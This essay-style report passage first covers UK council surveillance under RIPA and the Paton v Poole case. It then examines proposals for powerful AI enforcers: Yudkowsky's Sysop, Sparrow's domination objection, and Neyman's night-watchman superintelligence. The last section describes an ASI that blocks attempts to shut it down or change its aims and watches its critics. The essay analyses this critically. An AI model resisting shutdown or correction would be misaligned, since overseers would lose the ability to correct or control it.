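Parliament passed RIPA shortly before the Human Rights Act came into force, partly to give a clear legal basis to surveillance that public bodies already carried out. Preventing coercion was not its main purpose. One kind of surveillance it covers is *directed surveillance*, which means covertly watching someone for a specific investigation in a way that is likely to reveal private information. This is lawful if a designated official believes it is necessary on one of the permitted grounds and proportionate to its aim, and authorises it.

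A local council's ground for surveillance under RIPA was "preventing or detecting crime or of preventing disorder". Crime could mean anything from murder to dropping litter, and the designated official who approved the surveillance could be a manager at the same council. RIPA's wording was never limited to terrorism, but many people understood it as an anti-terror law. Solicitors Journal's *Council slammed over use of surveillance powers*, for example, describes it as an anti-terror power that councils had used against suspected litterers and parents.

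The best-known case began in January 2008, when Jenny Paton applied for a place for her youngest child at a popular primary school in Poole, on the south coast of England. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), Paton and her partner owned two properties, one inside the school's catchment area and one outside it. The application depended on where the family ordinarily lived on 11 January. Paton gave the address of the property inside the area, which was then up for sale.

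Two people phoned the council to say she was lying. One claimed she had boasted about it and that somebody was leaving lights on in an empty house. On the day of the second call, 8 February, the council's head of children's services asked for permission to watch the family, and its head of legal services gave it. The Home Office form they used listed national security among the grounds, probably because those words were already printed on it.

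From 10 February to 3 March, an education officer visited both properties every day. Usually he drove past to look for the family's car, but sometimes he parked and watched who got in and out. Once he followed Paton and her children along ten roads to a school. His targets included all three children, aged between three and ten. The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying* reports that the council had also used RIPA in two other catchment cases, and that its lawyer called the surveillance of Paton's family "minimally invasive of privacy".

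The officer concluded that the family lived outside the catchment area, but he had been watching in February and March to find out where they had lived in January. The council later interviewed Paton and her partner and decided that they had probably been living where she said, and their child got the school place.

Paton learned of the surveillance only because the council told her at that interview. With help from the civil liberties group Liberty, she complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. In July 2010 it ruled in the family's favour on three points:

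- **Purpose.** The council had been enforcing its admissions policy, not detecting crime. Nobody had named an offence on the form, and the council had shown no real intention of prosecuting her.
- **Necessity.** Nobody had considered whether it was necessary to watch the children, or whether less secretive methods would work.
- **Proportionality.** Even if there had been a crime, the council could have investigated it without making targets of three children who weren't suspected of anything.

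According to the Law Gazette, this was the first ruling the tribunal had published on a council's use of these surveillance powers, although RIPA was already ten years old. That may be because councils rarely misused the powers, or because people can't easily complain about surveillance they don't know about.

The ruling was also narrow. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop councils from watching other families for similar reasons. The tribunal had said so too. Another case might involve a reasonable suspicion of fraud, or Parliament might make it a specific crime to lie on a school application. Parents like Paton could then become legitimate targets without any change to RIPA.

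### The 2012 reforms

The government that took office in May 2010 had promised to stop councils from using RIPA unless a magistrate agreed and the crime was serious. It kept most of this promise. Since 1 November 2012, under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a council in England and Wales has needed a magistrate's approval to act on an authorisation for covert surveillance. Under an order that took effect the same day, a council may authorise directed surveillance only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

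Under the threshold, councils can no longer get authorisation to watch for people dropping litter or letting a dog foul the pavement, because those offences are punishable only by fines. But the threshold depends on the maximum penalty for the suspected offence, however trivial the actual conduct. Paton's case would have met it, because Poole said it had fraud in mind, which carries up to ten years in prison.

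A magistrate would have been more likely to stop the surveillance. Someone outside the council could have asked which crime it was investigating, why it needed to follow a three-year-old, and how watching a house in February would show who had slept there in January. These questions require no special legal skill, but the council's own officials failed to ask them because they wanted to settle the school place before offers went out in March.

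The reforms still control only authorisations, not all surveillance. Poole argued before the tribunal that surveillance without a valid authorisation isn't automatically unlawful, and RIPA contains a clause to that effect. But a council that goes ahead without a valid authorisation loses the Act's protection and may have to defend itself under human rights law, as Poole did without success.

### A wider idea and a wider use

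The offence of coercive control grew because people argued that the old idea of coercion was too narrow. Stark published his reasons, critics such as Hamilton could answer them, and Parliament voted on both the offence and its extension. The new cases also resemble the old ones, since a man who controls his wife through fear still harms her if he continues after she moves to her own flat.

Council surveillance spread without any such argument. Nobody persuaded Parliament that giving a false address on a school form was serious enough to justify following children. The officials in Poole had a complaint, a deadline and a power whose wording seemed to cover the case, so they used it, and at each step they could believe they were only applying the law.

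These two kinds of growth can also reinforce each other. A vague word like "controlling" lets officials apply it more broadly later, however good the reasons for adopting it were. Every new criminal offence gives investigators something else to look for, as the tribunal's remark about school applications shows.

Council surveillance was still fairly easy to cut back. Each operation required a form, which left a record of who had approved what and why, and Paton could take that record to a tribunal the council didn't control. Newspapers covered the case. Ministers lost very little by restraining councils, and councils can't resist an Act of Parliament. Poole had changed its policy before it lost. In October 2008 a committee of councillors recommended that it stop using surveillance for school admissions, and the council's cabinet agreed. After the ruling, Poole apologised to the family and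 said it would no longer use RIPA in such cases, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*.

The reversal was only partial. Councils kept the power for more serious offences, and the new limits didn't apply to the police or the intelligence agencies. Ministers were much less willing to restrict the agencies than the councils, and in 2016 Parliament gave the agencies' bulk collection of communications data an explicit basis in law.

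Repealing the coercive-control offence would be harder, and probably wrong. Parliament would have to tell thousands of victims that what happened to them was no longer a crime. Because the offence protects real victims, it will keep its supporters even if it also causes some unjustified investigations, whereas a power that officials have misused can lose its supporters once the misuse becomes public.

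Two laws from one country can't establish that enforcement always expands, especially when they were chosen because their use expanded. A fair test would take a large sample of laws, chosen without knowing what became of them, and count how many grew, shrank or stayed the same in scope. Some would have shrunk, as when Parliament decriminalised attempted suicide in 1961. In 1967 it also legalised private sex between two men over 21 in England and Wales. Until then, police had investigated it by questioning men about their lovers and reading their letters.

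## Yudkowsky's system operator and his later case for fixed rules

The officials in Poole followed a family to settle a school place before March. An AI system in their position would have had no career to protect and perhaps no desire for power. Yudkowsky (2001) thought this mattered greatly. His book-length paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, is a plan for an AI that stays benevolent as it becomes far more intelligent than humans. He argued that people fear power because they live among humans, who evolved to abuse it, and he saw no grounds for expecting the same of minds in general. He therefore thought a benevolent AI should gain as much power as it could, as fast as it could, but only if humans alone are corruptible.

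Such an AI might become a "Sysop", short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer system. It would operate beneath every community in the solar system and stop people from attacking or tormenting one another. Alexander later gave this job to UniGov.

### The ace of spades

Yudkowsky developed the idea by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel have become software and live in "polises", communities that each run on a computer perhaps a few metres across. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why the polises live in peace, since a single aggressor could start a war even though everyone is free, rich and immortal.

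Whether the aggressor would win depends on whether weapons or defences are stronger at the limits of technology, and Yudkowsky thought either was possible. If weapons are stronger, one hostile polis can destroy the others. If defences are stronger, the polises are safe from one another, but no outsider can stop a polis whose rulers create trillions of people to torture them. He called this a "hell polis" and considered it an even worse problem than war. A right of exit wouldn't help the victims, because nobody outside could break in to enforce it.

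Yudkowsky also doubted that a peaceful set of polises could last long enough to matter. He imagined fifteen AIs that outgrow humans, each founding its own polis with its own idea of what is good. Twelve are good, two are evil but keep to themselves, and the last is an aggressor that takes over everyone who isn't already behind an existing AI's defences. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards for long enough that the ace of spades turns up.

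If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among the first 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Among the first 500 it is over 99%. These figures assume that the chance stays at 1%. If people get better at building AIs and the chance halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk stays below 2% however many they build. The existing AIs might also stop anyone from building a dangerous new one, but they would have to watch every workshop in the solar system, and that is a large part of the job Yudkowsky wanted to give the Sysop.

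The hell polis is a harder case, because better defences make it worse. Someone could reply, as Kukathas does about closed sects, that a power able to rescue the victims would be more dangerous than the abuses it stopped. That reply is more plausible for a village than for a place that exists to torture trillions of people.

### An "illegal operation"

Under the Sysop, communities could still have their own rules, running on top of it as programs run on an operating system. If someone designed a community in which he could create and abuse another sentient being, the Sysop would step in. People who wanted to remain biological could stay on Earth, where the Sysop would keep a presence that Yudkowsky hoped would be "utterly unobtrusive". It would stop anyone there from launching a hell polis or building an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

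In a footnote, he suggested how this might feel to someone who hates interference. Such a person could do whatever they liked with any matter they controlled, and wouldn't notice the Sysop until they tried to turn some of that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he thought it showed that omnipotence "does not imply meddlesomeness".

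The footnote describes how seldom the Sysop would act, but not how much it would have to know. To block the laser, it has to work out what the matter is about to become, where the beam will point, and whether the neighbour has hired the man to demolish the house. To protect AIs from torment, it has to inspect the programs on every home computer and decide which of them can suffer. In this report's terms, the Sysop has total reach despite its short scope.

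The Sysop would also have to do more than it first appears. Yudkowsky imagined it sweeping the Earth with microscopic machines and offering each of the six billion people alive an equal share of the solar system. But people who exist as software can copy themselves. Someone who doubled his numbers every second would have about 8.6 billion copies after 33 seconds, and if the Sysop redivided the solar system equally per head, they would own more than half of it. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that the Sysop divide everything once, keep track of property afterwards, and let nobody create a new citizen without giving it enough matter, energy or computing power to live on.

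He meant this only as proof that the problem has a solution. Still, an enforcer that began by stopping attacks would also decide who owns what and who may have children. Hale had pointed out that a state can't protect property without helping to decide who can coerce whom. The Sysop would go further by also handing out the property.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky proposed that programmers build a benevolent AI rather than a Sysop. The AI would create a Sysop only if it predicted that this would turn out well. Yudkowsky would have given up the idea of a Sysop if someone had shown that hell polises and aggressors weren't a real danger, or that a Sysop wouldn't help. He also listed claims that, if true, would lead a benevolent AI to leave many independent civilisations alone. One was that no single entity can be trusted with power. Another was that people who hate Sysops would suffer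 more frustration than the inhabitants of hell polises.

This gives critics a way to win the argument, but the AI would judge whether they had won. Yudkowsky also called all the claims on his list factual. One of them is that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is wrong, which clearly isn't a factual claim, because no prediction about the results could settle it.

### Pets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised another objection that doesn't depend on predictions. He argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master. Luck (2024) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Freedom, AI and God*. Sparrow starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep us as pets if we are lucky. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would like that, but Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster for human freedom.

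He relies on Pettit's account of domination. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control how it did so, so it would dominate everyone even if it never interfered. Yudkowsky's footnote doesn't answer this, because he promises only that the Sysop would rarely use its power. The man with the invisible Sysop is in the same position as Pettit's slave with a kindly master, except that the man may not know he has a master.

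One reply is to let people contest the Sysop's decisions. The Sysop could publish its rules, explain each refusal, hear appeals and change a rule after losing a vote. This would be an improvement, because people could correct its mistakes and wouldn't have to guess what it would do. Pettit asks for much the same from a state.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and listens to the answer, but he doesn't think this is enough. A government must justify itself to its citizens and lose power if they aren't convinced, and as a last resort they can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, which, unlike Kavka's tyrant, wouldn't need anyone's obedience. Its court of appeal would therefore work only as long as the superintelligence chose to obey it.

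Perhaps designers could make the Sysop unable to want to break the rules. Sparrow accepts that an AI that *couldn't* act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build one, and he wonders whether something with such fixed desires would really be an intelligent agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, though it doesn't show that anyone could build such an AI. Most people can't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent.

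Luck doesn't want such an AI anyway. He imagines a future humanity that becomes rich, decadent and frightened, and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can steps in. The second future is clearly better, so Luck concludes that people should want to be only "optimally" free, with a good dominator that interferes when that is right. He compares this with parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children would lose care and intimacy if parents had no power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.

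Children grow up, though, and Luck says he isn't claiming that adults are like children. His alien example also supports a broader power than a defender of a limited enforcer would want, because Luck's AI may interfere whenever this is right and isn't limited to a list of forbidden acts. It would leave alone a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, stop one who burns a child with a cigarette, and use its own judgement about everything in between. Hobbes gave his sovereign the same freedom to decide when to step in.

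Luck also points out that Sparrow's argument, if it works, shows that nobody should want even a perfectly good God to exist. Someone who hopes that God exists therefore has to reject one of its premises, while other people can accept the conclusion.

The best defence of the Sysop compares it with what people would suffer without it. Suppose a billion people live in a thousand polises with equal populations, and torturers control ten of the polises. Without a Sysop, ten million people are at the torturers' mercy. With one, nobody is tortured unless the Sysop goes wrong. If it has a chance *q* of going wrong and treating everyone as badly as the torturers would, the expected number of victims is *q* times a billion. On these figures, the Sysop reduces the expected number of victims only if *q* is below 1%.

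Nobody knows how to estimate *q*, which includes more than corruption. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile. Even with no lust for power, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces because its designers had misunderstood what they were teaching it.

Sparrow could add that counting victims leaves out what the other 990 million have lost, since they now live under a power they can't resist. But Pettit thinks domination varies in intensity and extent, so someone who accepts his theory should also weigh the two situations. Ten million people under torturers seems worse than a billion people under a Sysop that leaves them alone, but the comparison is much harder if the Sysop might not leave them alone.

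Luck makes a version of this reply when he says that a terrorist organisation should be dominated if nothing else would stop it from committing an atrocity, and most people would agree. But this justifies power only over the terrorists, and the Sysop would need power over everyone to be sure of finding them.

### Help that leaves nothing to do

Sparrow worries about power that nobody uses. In his essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky worried instead that a powerful AI could harm people by helping them too well.

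The essay begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had gritted his teeth at school when teachers told him that medieval rabbis were always wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that judges followed precedent out of a similar respect for the past. Engineers don't work that way, so why should courts? He later learned that the point is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. The law doesn't have to make the world perfect. It has to provide a stable setting in which people can improve their own lives. (A commenter told him that Hayek had got there first.)

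Strong help can spoil this in two ways. People who believe help will always come may stop trying, as some children do when their parents leave them a hundred million dollars. Help can also be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them.

Yudkowsky explains the second danger with an example about money. An AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750 if it leaves her alone. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. At first sight she has earned 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do:

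| She earns | Top-up AI gives | Her total | Flat-gift AI gives | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Under the first AI, every dollar she earns up to a million reduces the AI's gift by a dollar, so working up to that point doesn't change her total. Under the second, she keeps every dollar she earns. If she works, the second AI gives her four thousand times as much as the first, yet it interferes less with her life.

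The woman can't see the difference, since either way she gets $250, works hard and ends up rich. Yudkowsky argues that it still matters, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do, just as they want a lover who is a real person and not a convincing puppet. A commenter objected that her choices still matter under the first AI, because they decide whether she spends her life working or idle. That is true, but she may have been working for the money.

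He also considers an AI that gives her the flat million because it has calculated that she will then have exactly $1,999,750, the total it wants for her. This AI does exactly what the flat-gift AI does, but one of the voices in his imaginary debate still objects to it, which seems to make her freedom depend on the AI's private reasoning. A commenter suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. If it would have adjusted its gift to keep her total the same, she doesn't control the outcome.

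Preventing coercion deliberately cuts the same link. If a man can't rob a bank whatever he does, his choices no longer affect whether it gets robbed. Few people would object. But the victims' choices stop mattering too, because a shopkeeper's locks and a parent's vigilance make no difference if nobody can be robbed or kidnapped. Most people would probably be glad to give those up as well. The danger is greater if the enforcer prevents crimes by steering people's lives. It might predict that a young man will become violent at thirty and arrange for him to meet a different girlfriend at twenty. He would never get an error message, and he would have lost control over much more than whether he committed the crime.

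### Whether a ban can work like gravity

Yudkowsky's solution was to help people through fixed rules. He wrote that people will pray to anything in the world that resembles a god. But nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. They learn how it works and build wings. A superintelligence could therefore give people a world with better fixed rules that are simple enough to understand and use, and then stop meddling. He offered this as a minimum standard for any other kind of help.

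Many people already prefer this kind of help from governments. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* wanted unemployment benefit to follow fixed rules, such as a set amount each week for a set number of weeks, rather than have an official decide what each person deserves or try to improve them by paying them less.

Another commenter objected that the rules might be so complex that they "effectively require intelligence" to apply, because the improvements people want depend on complicated everyday ideas that have no simple physical description. People would then live in a world run by an alien mind that happened to be on their side. They might find it easier to deal with a god who seemed like a person, because humans are good at understanding people.

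A reply in the thread points out that judges also reason in very complicated ways, but people can predict them because people reason in similar ways. By this standard, a judge is simpler than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which are far shorter but baffle most people. Another reply says that only the rules have to be understandable, not whatever produced them.

These replies show that a ban on coercion could be predictable, since most people already know roughly what would count as kidnapping. But gravity makes a brick fall the same way whether a builder drops it by accident or a murderer drops it on purpose. A ban on coercion has to treat these cases differently, so enforcing it requires information about the people involved.

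A cruder rule could work without this information. Suppose a superintelligence changed the world so that blades went blunt whenever they touched human skin. Everyone could learn this rule quickly, and nobody would have to be watched. But surgeons couldn't operate. If the rule made an exception for patients who consent, a judge would have to find out whether the patient consented, whether she understood the operation and whether her husband had threatened her. The rule would then no longer apply automatically, as gravity does, and applying it would require private information about her marriage.

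Crude rules are also easy to get around, and the clearer and more fixed a rule is, the more precisely abusers can work out what it still allows. Yudkowsky admired people for learning how gravity works and using it for their own purposes, but people would do the same with a ban on coercion. If blades don't work, a robber can use a club. If no physical force works, a man can still control his wife by threatening to take the children or by emptying their bank account.

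Human societies cope with this by changing their rules. *Just Make a New Rule!* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a society's rules don't need to express all its values or close every loophole, because people hold those values themselves and mostly act on them without the law's help. The essay contrasts this with the goals that people give to AI systems, where a loophole can be disastrous. A ban that worked like gravity would fall between the two. Most ordinary people would not want to exploit it, but if an abuser found a loophole, nobody could close it. Giving somebody the power to close it would mean that people had someone to pray to again.

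Yudkowsky complained that modern legal systems fail his test because nobody can know all the rules. A commenter on his essay proposed that the whole law should be short enough for one person to read in a month, with eight hours' sleep a night. At 250 words a minute and 16 hours a day, this allows about seven million words, which is still generous. But other commenters doubted that shorter laws would be simpler. If a statute doesn't mention a difficult case, a court has to decide it, so the complexity moves from the text to the judge. "Nobody may coerce anybody" is four words long, but whoever applied it would have to work out almost all of what it means in practice.

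Any judge also makes mistakes. One commenter imagined two criminal courts, one that acquits 30% of guilty defendants and convicts 1% of innocent ones, and another that acquits 1% of guilty defendants and convicts 30% of innocent ones. Courts hear only the cases that police bring them, but an enforcer that prevents crimes has to judge everyone. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million are planning something forbidden. The enforcer would stop 700 of them and block 9,990 innocent people with the first court's error rates, or stop 990 and block 299,700 with the second's. A superintelligence would presumably do far better than either court, but unlike a physical law such as gravity, it would still have to choose which kind of mistake to risk more often.

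Even a perfectly predictable ban wouldn't fully answer Sparrow's objection. If the superintelligence can change the rules, people still depend on its goodwill, however long it has kept its word. It could avoid this by building the rules into the world and giving up its power to change them. The rules would then be like gravity, which constrains people without anyone dominating them. But nobody could ever correct a mistake in the rules. In 2004, Yudkowsky had already given this severe form of lock-in as a reason not to fix such rules in advance.

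### Who would write the rules

The 2004 essay had a larger aim than the Sysop's rules. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and then to act where those wishes agreed. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in the relevant sense.

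Yudkowsky thought that such an AI could make the world a good place to live by choosing a small set of background rules, without trying to perfect every detail of people's lives. He meant rules that seem like the behaviour of nature, not legal regulations. He would gladly have replaced nature's current rule that people age, weaken and die. He thought people should be able to understand and predict the new rules, and learn all of them in a reasonable time.

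But he didn't want programmers to build this into the AI from the start. He thought the idea was complicated, might be wrong, and mattered only if people wanted to live in such a world. It would also be harder to remove later than to add. The AI should begin only with the task of finding out what humanity would want, and could adopt background rules if it found that humanity would want them.

For the same reason, he distrusted anyone who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral commandments. Humans care about hundreds of things, so a list of ten would leave out most of them. An AI that pursued only the listed ones might keep people safe but take away their freedom. His example was Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect humans from all pain and distress but leave them no liberty.

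A ban on coercion looks like a list of this kind with one item. It matters whether the AI treats the ban as a goal or as a limit. An AI with the goal of reducing coercion has a reason to keep people apart, because people who never meet can't coerce each other, while an AI that only refuses certain acts has no such reason. The "illegal operation" error is a limit of this kind, and later proposals for a night-watchman superintelligence are also meant to keep the enforcer's job narrow. But an enforcer that must prevent every forbidden act has some of the same incentives as an AI with the goal, since isolated people are easier to watch.

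Yudkowsky suspected that most people's extrapolated wishes would sometimes allow people to affect one another without consent, and he didn't promise that humanity would choose to ban every unwanted interference. An AI that followed only a baby's own wishes, for instance, might never let the baby grow into an adult human, because six-month-old babies have no plans to become adults. He accepted that he might be in a small minority whose views led to pure libertarianism, and that he would then have thrown away his chance to get it.

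The essay also describes a rule for weighing people's wishes, though Yudkowsky had come to regard the rule as optional by the time he published the essay. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about, and the narrower the thing to be prevented, the less agreement it would take. This caution is sensible if the AI might make a terrible mistake. But the rule would also make narrow prohibitions easy to add, and a hundred of them could restrict people as much as one broad prohibition that would never have won enough support.

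Yudkowsky thought one advantage of his plan was that humanity would never hand its future to "an external god". The AI would change any rule that people would scream at, and if it predicted that they would scream later, it would change the rule now. He expected the system to turn into direct voting once people were wise enough that their votes matched what they really wanted.

Until then, however, the AI would decide what people would want, which Pettit would call paternalism. As Luck explains, Pettit thinks people act paternalistically, and therefore dominate someone, when they interfere according to their own view of that person's interests and discount the person's own view. Yudkowsky agreed as far as humans are concerned. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes.

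Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives. One possible precaution was a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took charge and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure whether this would be necessary, and he thought it would be hard to set up safely.

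## A night-watchman superintelligence to keep world peace

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes that the leading powers agree on a short list of duties, build a superintelligence (ASI, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks) to carry them out, and leave almost everything else for later. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an AI to find out what humanity would want before anyone settled the rules. Neyman took the name "night-watchman" from Nozick's minimal state, but his watchman mainly protects countries from one another.

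Neyman wrote the post after a week at Forethought, a research organisation that doesn't endorse the proposal. He asks what people should do with AI once they can align it, that is, build it to reliably pursue the goals they intend. He expects the world to be dangerous even then. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could use it to make a deadly virus. If only one country has it, the others might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy get permanently ahead.

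He imagines that the United States and China are racing to build an ASI, and that people expect AI to go from assisting human decision-makers to far surpassing them within a year or two. In this scenario, researchers have solved alignment, and both governments are worried enough to sign a treaty with the watchman at its centre.

The treaty may be as hard to achieve as aligning the superintelligence. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government research programme on AI safety, sketched a similar watchman in 2022. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he now thinks deals to slow down frontier AI are no longer feasible, because China has set out to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He still thinks the two countries could agree to restrict misuse. Neyman's treaty would require more, since each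 side would have to give up building its own superintelligence.

### Armies and garages

The watchman's first duty is to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus. If Russia prepares to invade Poland, the watchman tells the Russian government that the attack will fail. If the army advances anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman expects the warning to be enough. But the warning is credible only if the watchman can disarm every army on Earth, including those of the countries that built it.

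The watchman must also watch for threats, and Neyman wants this surveillance to be minimally intrusive. He says it is easy to see an invasion coming, and he guesses that spotting bioterrorists won't be very hard either, but he doesn't explain how. Satellites can detect tanks gathering at a border, but if somebody can make a virus in a garage, the watchman needs some way of knowing what happens inside.

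One commenter on Neyman's post suggested that investigators who enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons could search far more widely than police, provided they never revealed anything else they saw. Police enforce so many laws that unlimited search powers would let them pry into everything. An AI investigator could have its memory erased after writing its report, whereas a human would remember what they found in someone's bedroom.

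Another commenter replied that nobody would believe the searches were only for bioweapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other things. The officials in Poole similarly used much weaker powers for other purposes. Erasing the AI's memories would make the surveillance less harmful if people could verify the erasure, but the AI would still have to look inside private places such as bedrooms.

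### Rivals and saboteurs

The next two duties follow from the watchman's need to survive. Another ASI could defeat it, so it either blocks training runs that might produce one or audits the new system to make sure it won't do anything the watchman would want to prevent. This might require overseeing the training closely.

Neyman recognises that countries will want powerful AI of their own. He therefore gives the watchman a duty to keep improving itself, so that it can safely allow other systems to become more capable too. He suggests letting it earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

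Suppose, as a crude rule, that no country may run an AI with more than a tenth of the watchman's computing power. Twenty countries at the limit would together have twice as much as the watchman. The watchman would have to set the limit below a twentieth or make sure that the countries never combined forces. Every time the countries wanted to double their limit, the watchman would have to double in size too. It would keep the same short list of duties but become a growing part of the economy.

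Nozick's protection company also judged its rivals in advance, but it was supposed to leave alone any whose methods were reliable. The watchman can't be as tolerant, because misjudging one rival could leave it unable to protect anybody.

The watchman must also stop people from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed on. Otherwise, an invader would begin by switching it off. But the rule also applies to people who correctly conclude that the watchman is malfunctioning. To catch plots against itself, it would need to watch its critics, some of whom might be the first to notice a malfunction.

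### Keeping the future open

The remaining duties serve Neyman's further aim, which is for humanity to avoid permanent decisions until it is safer and wiser. The philosopher Will MacAskill has a similar goal, which he calls "viatopia". As Wiblin summarises it, people don't yet know what an ideal future looks like, so they should aim for a good way station from which society can steer itself towards one.

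The watchman blocks early claims to space to keep it open. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave each of the other great powers a part of Canada and gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange. He thinks nobody today should honour such a treaty, because its signatories couldn't speak for later generations and didn't understand what they were giving up. Similarly, if Singapore now bought a large part of the universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. He hasn't worked out when the watchman should allow claims.

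A commenter called this duty unnecessary because everyone would ignore the English claim. Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. They often renegotiated it, and other countries mostly disregarded it. But those countries could contest the claims with ships and guns. Under a watchman that forbids war, nobody could seize a planet from whoever settled it first, so a premature claim might last far longer than any claim in history, and the duty is partly a remedy for this problem that the watchman would create.

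Neyman says very little about preventing other kinds of lock-in, though this could become the watchman's largest task. His example is a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. Nearly every government has police, surveillance and some use for AI, so the watchman would have to judge which governments their citizens could still remove. It would need to examine elections, courts and the loyalty of soldiers, or of any machines that replaced them.

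Finally, the watchman prevents underhanded negotiation. Neyman's example is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Americans may legally draw such pictures, so the watchman can't just look for threats of illegal acts. It would have to decide that this threat is extortion while a threat to raise tariffs is ordinary bargaining, which is the old problem of the moral baseline. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. The watchman would also have to listen to private diplomatic talks. Countries can bargain harshly for decades without going to war, so it's hard to justify policing negotiation as part of keeping the peace.

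### People whose own state coerces them

Neyman doesn't think the watchman needs to deal with individual murders and other small-scale crimes, because states can handle them in the usual ways. Leaving them out keeps the list short and makes it easier for governments to accept.

A narrow mandate may not greatly reduce what the watchman sees. While checking a garage for viruses, it might find that the owner is planning to kill his wife. Neyman's rules wouldn't require it to do anything. If newspapers later reported that it had known, many people would demand that murder be added to the list of things it must prevent. They would have a good argument, because the watchman already had the information and could easily have saved her.

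The choice has worse consequences for people whose own government is the offender. A journalist whom the police are holding in a secret prison can't turn to them for help. The watchman might even make her government stronger. Suppose the government has 100,000 soldiers and keeps 60,000 at the border. Once the watchman guards the border, the government can use all 100,000 at home, and no foreign army will ever overthrow it. But it can also no longer justify emergency powers by pointing to foreign enemies, and its citizens may resent paying for an army that has nobody to fight. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

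The watchman would act against genocide and perhaps against a permanent AI-run dictatorship. Many governments torture prisoners, ban religions or stop people from leaving without committing genocide or becoming such a dictatorship. Their victims would have no right to the watchman's help, even though it would be strong enough to free them.

Dalrymple's version was meant for individuals. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his 2022 description of an AI that would guarantee a basic level of security to each of its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans. The AI would score each citizen by how badly others had violated their boundaries and how far they fell short of a basic share of natural resources. The absence of violations would count as zero, and violations would count as negative. The AI would try to maximise the lowest score.

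If three citizens score −1, −4 and −9, the overall score is −9, and the AI helps the third citizen first. This prevents it from sacrificing one person for the convenience of many. But if it can't help the third citizen, it gains nothing by helping the second. It also loses nothing if somebody injures the first, so long as her score stays above −9. A serious design would need a better formula, and the AI would need to know how everyone on Earth was being treated. Dalrymple also accepted that everything would be lost if the watchman ever failed.

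### Taiwan and East Pakistan

China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so its government might refuse to sign a treaty that protected the island. Neyman would prefer that China not invade, but he suggests that the treaty might need an exception for Taiwan to get China to sign, which he says would be sad.

The exception would have to specify what the watchman does if the United States sends ships to defend Taiwan. Stopping the ships would help China conquer the island, while letting both sides fight would permit the kind of war between great powers that the watchman was built to prevent. A commenter raised a subtler case in which China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Taiwan would probably arrest the officers, and China might then send soldiers to rescue them. To decide who the aggressor was, the watchman would have to judge whose police have authority in Taiwan, which is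 what the dispute is about.

Neyman is optimistic about such compromises because the American states wrote a constitution despite disagreeing about the slave trade and how many representatives each state should have. They all wanted a union, so they had many acceptable deals to choose from. But one of the deals they made stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808. That deal came at the expense of people who had no vote, as a Taiwan exception would.

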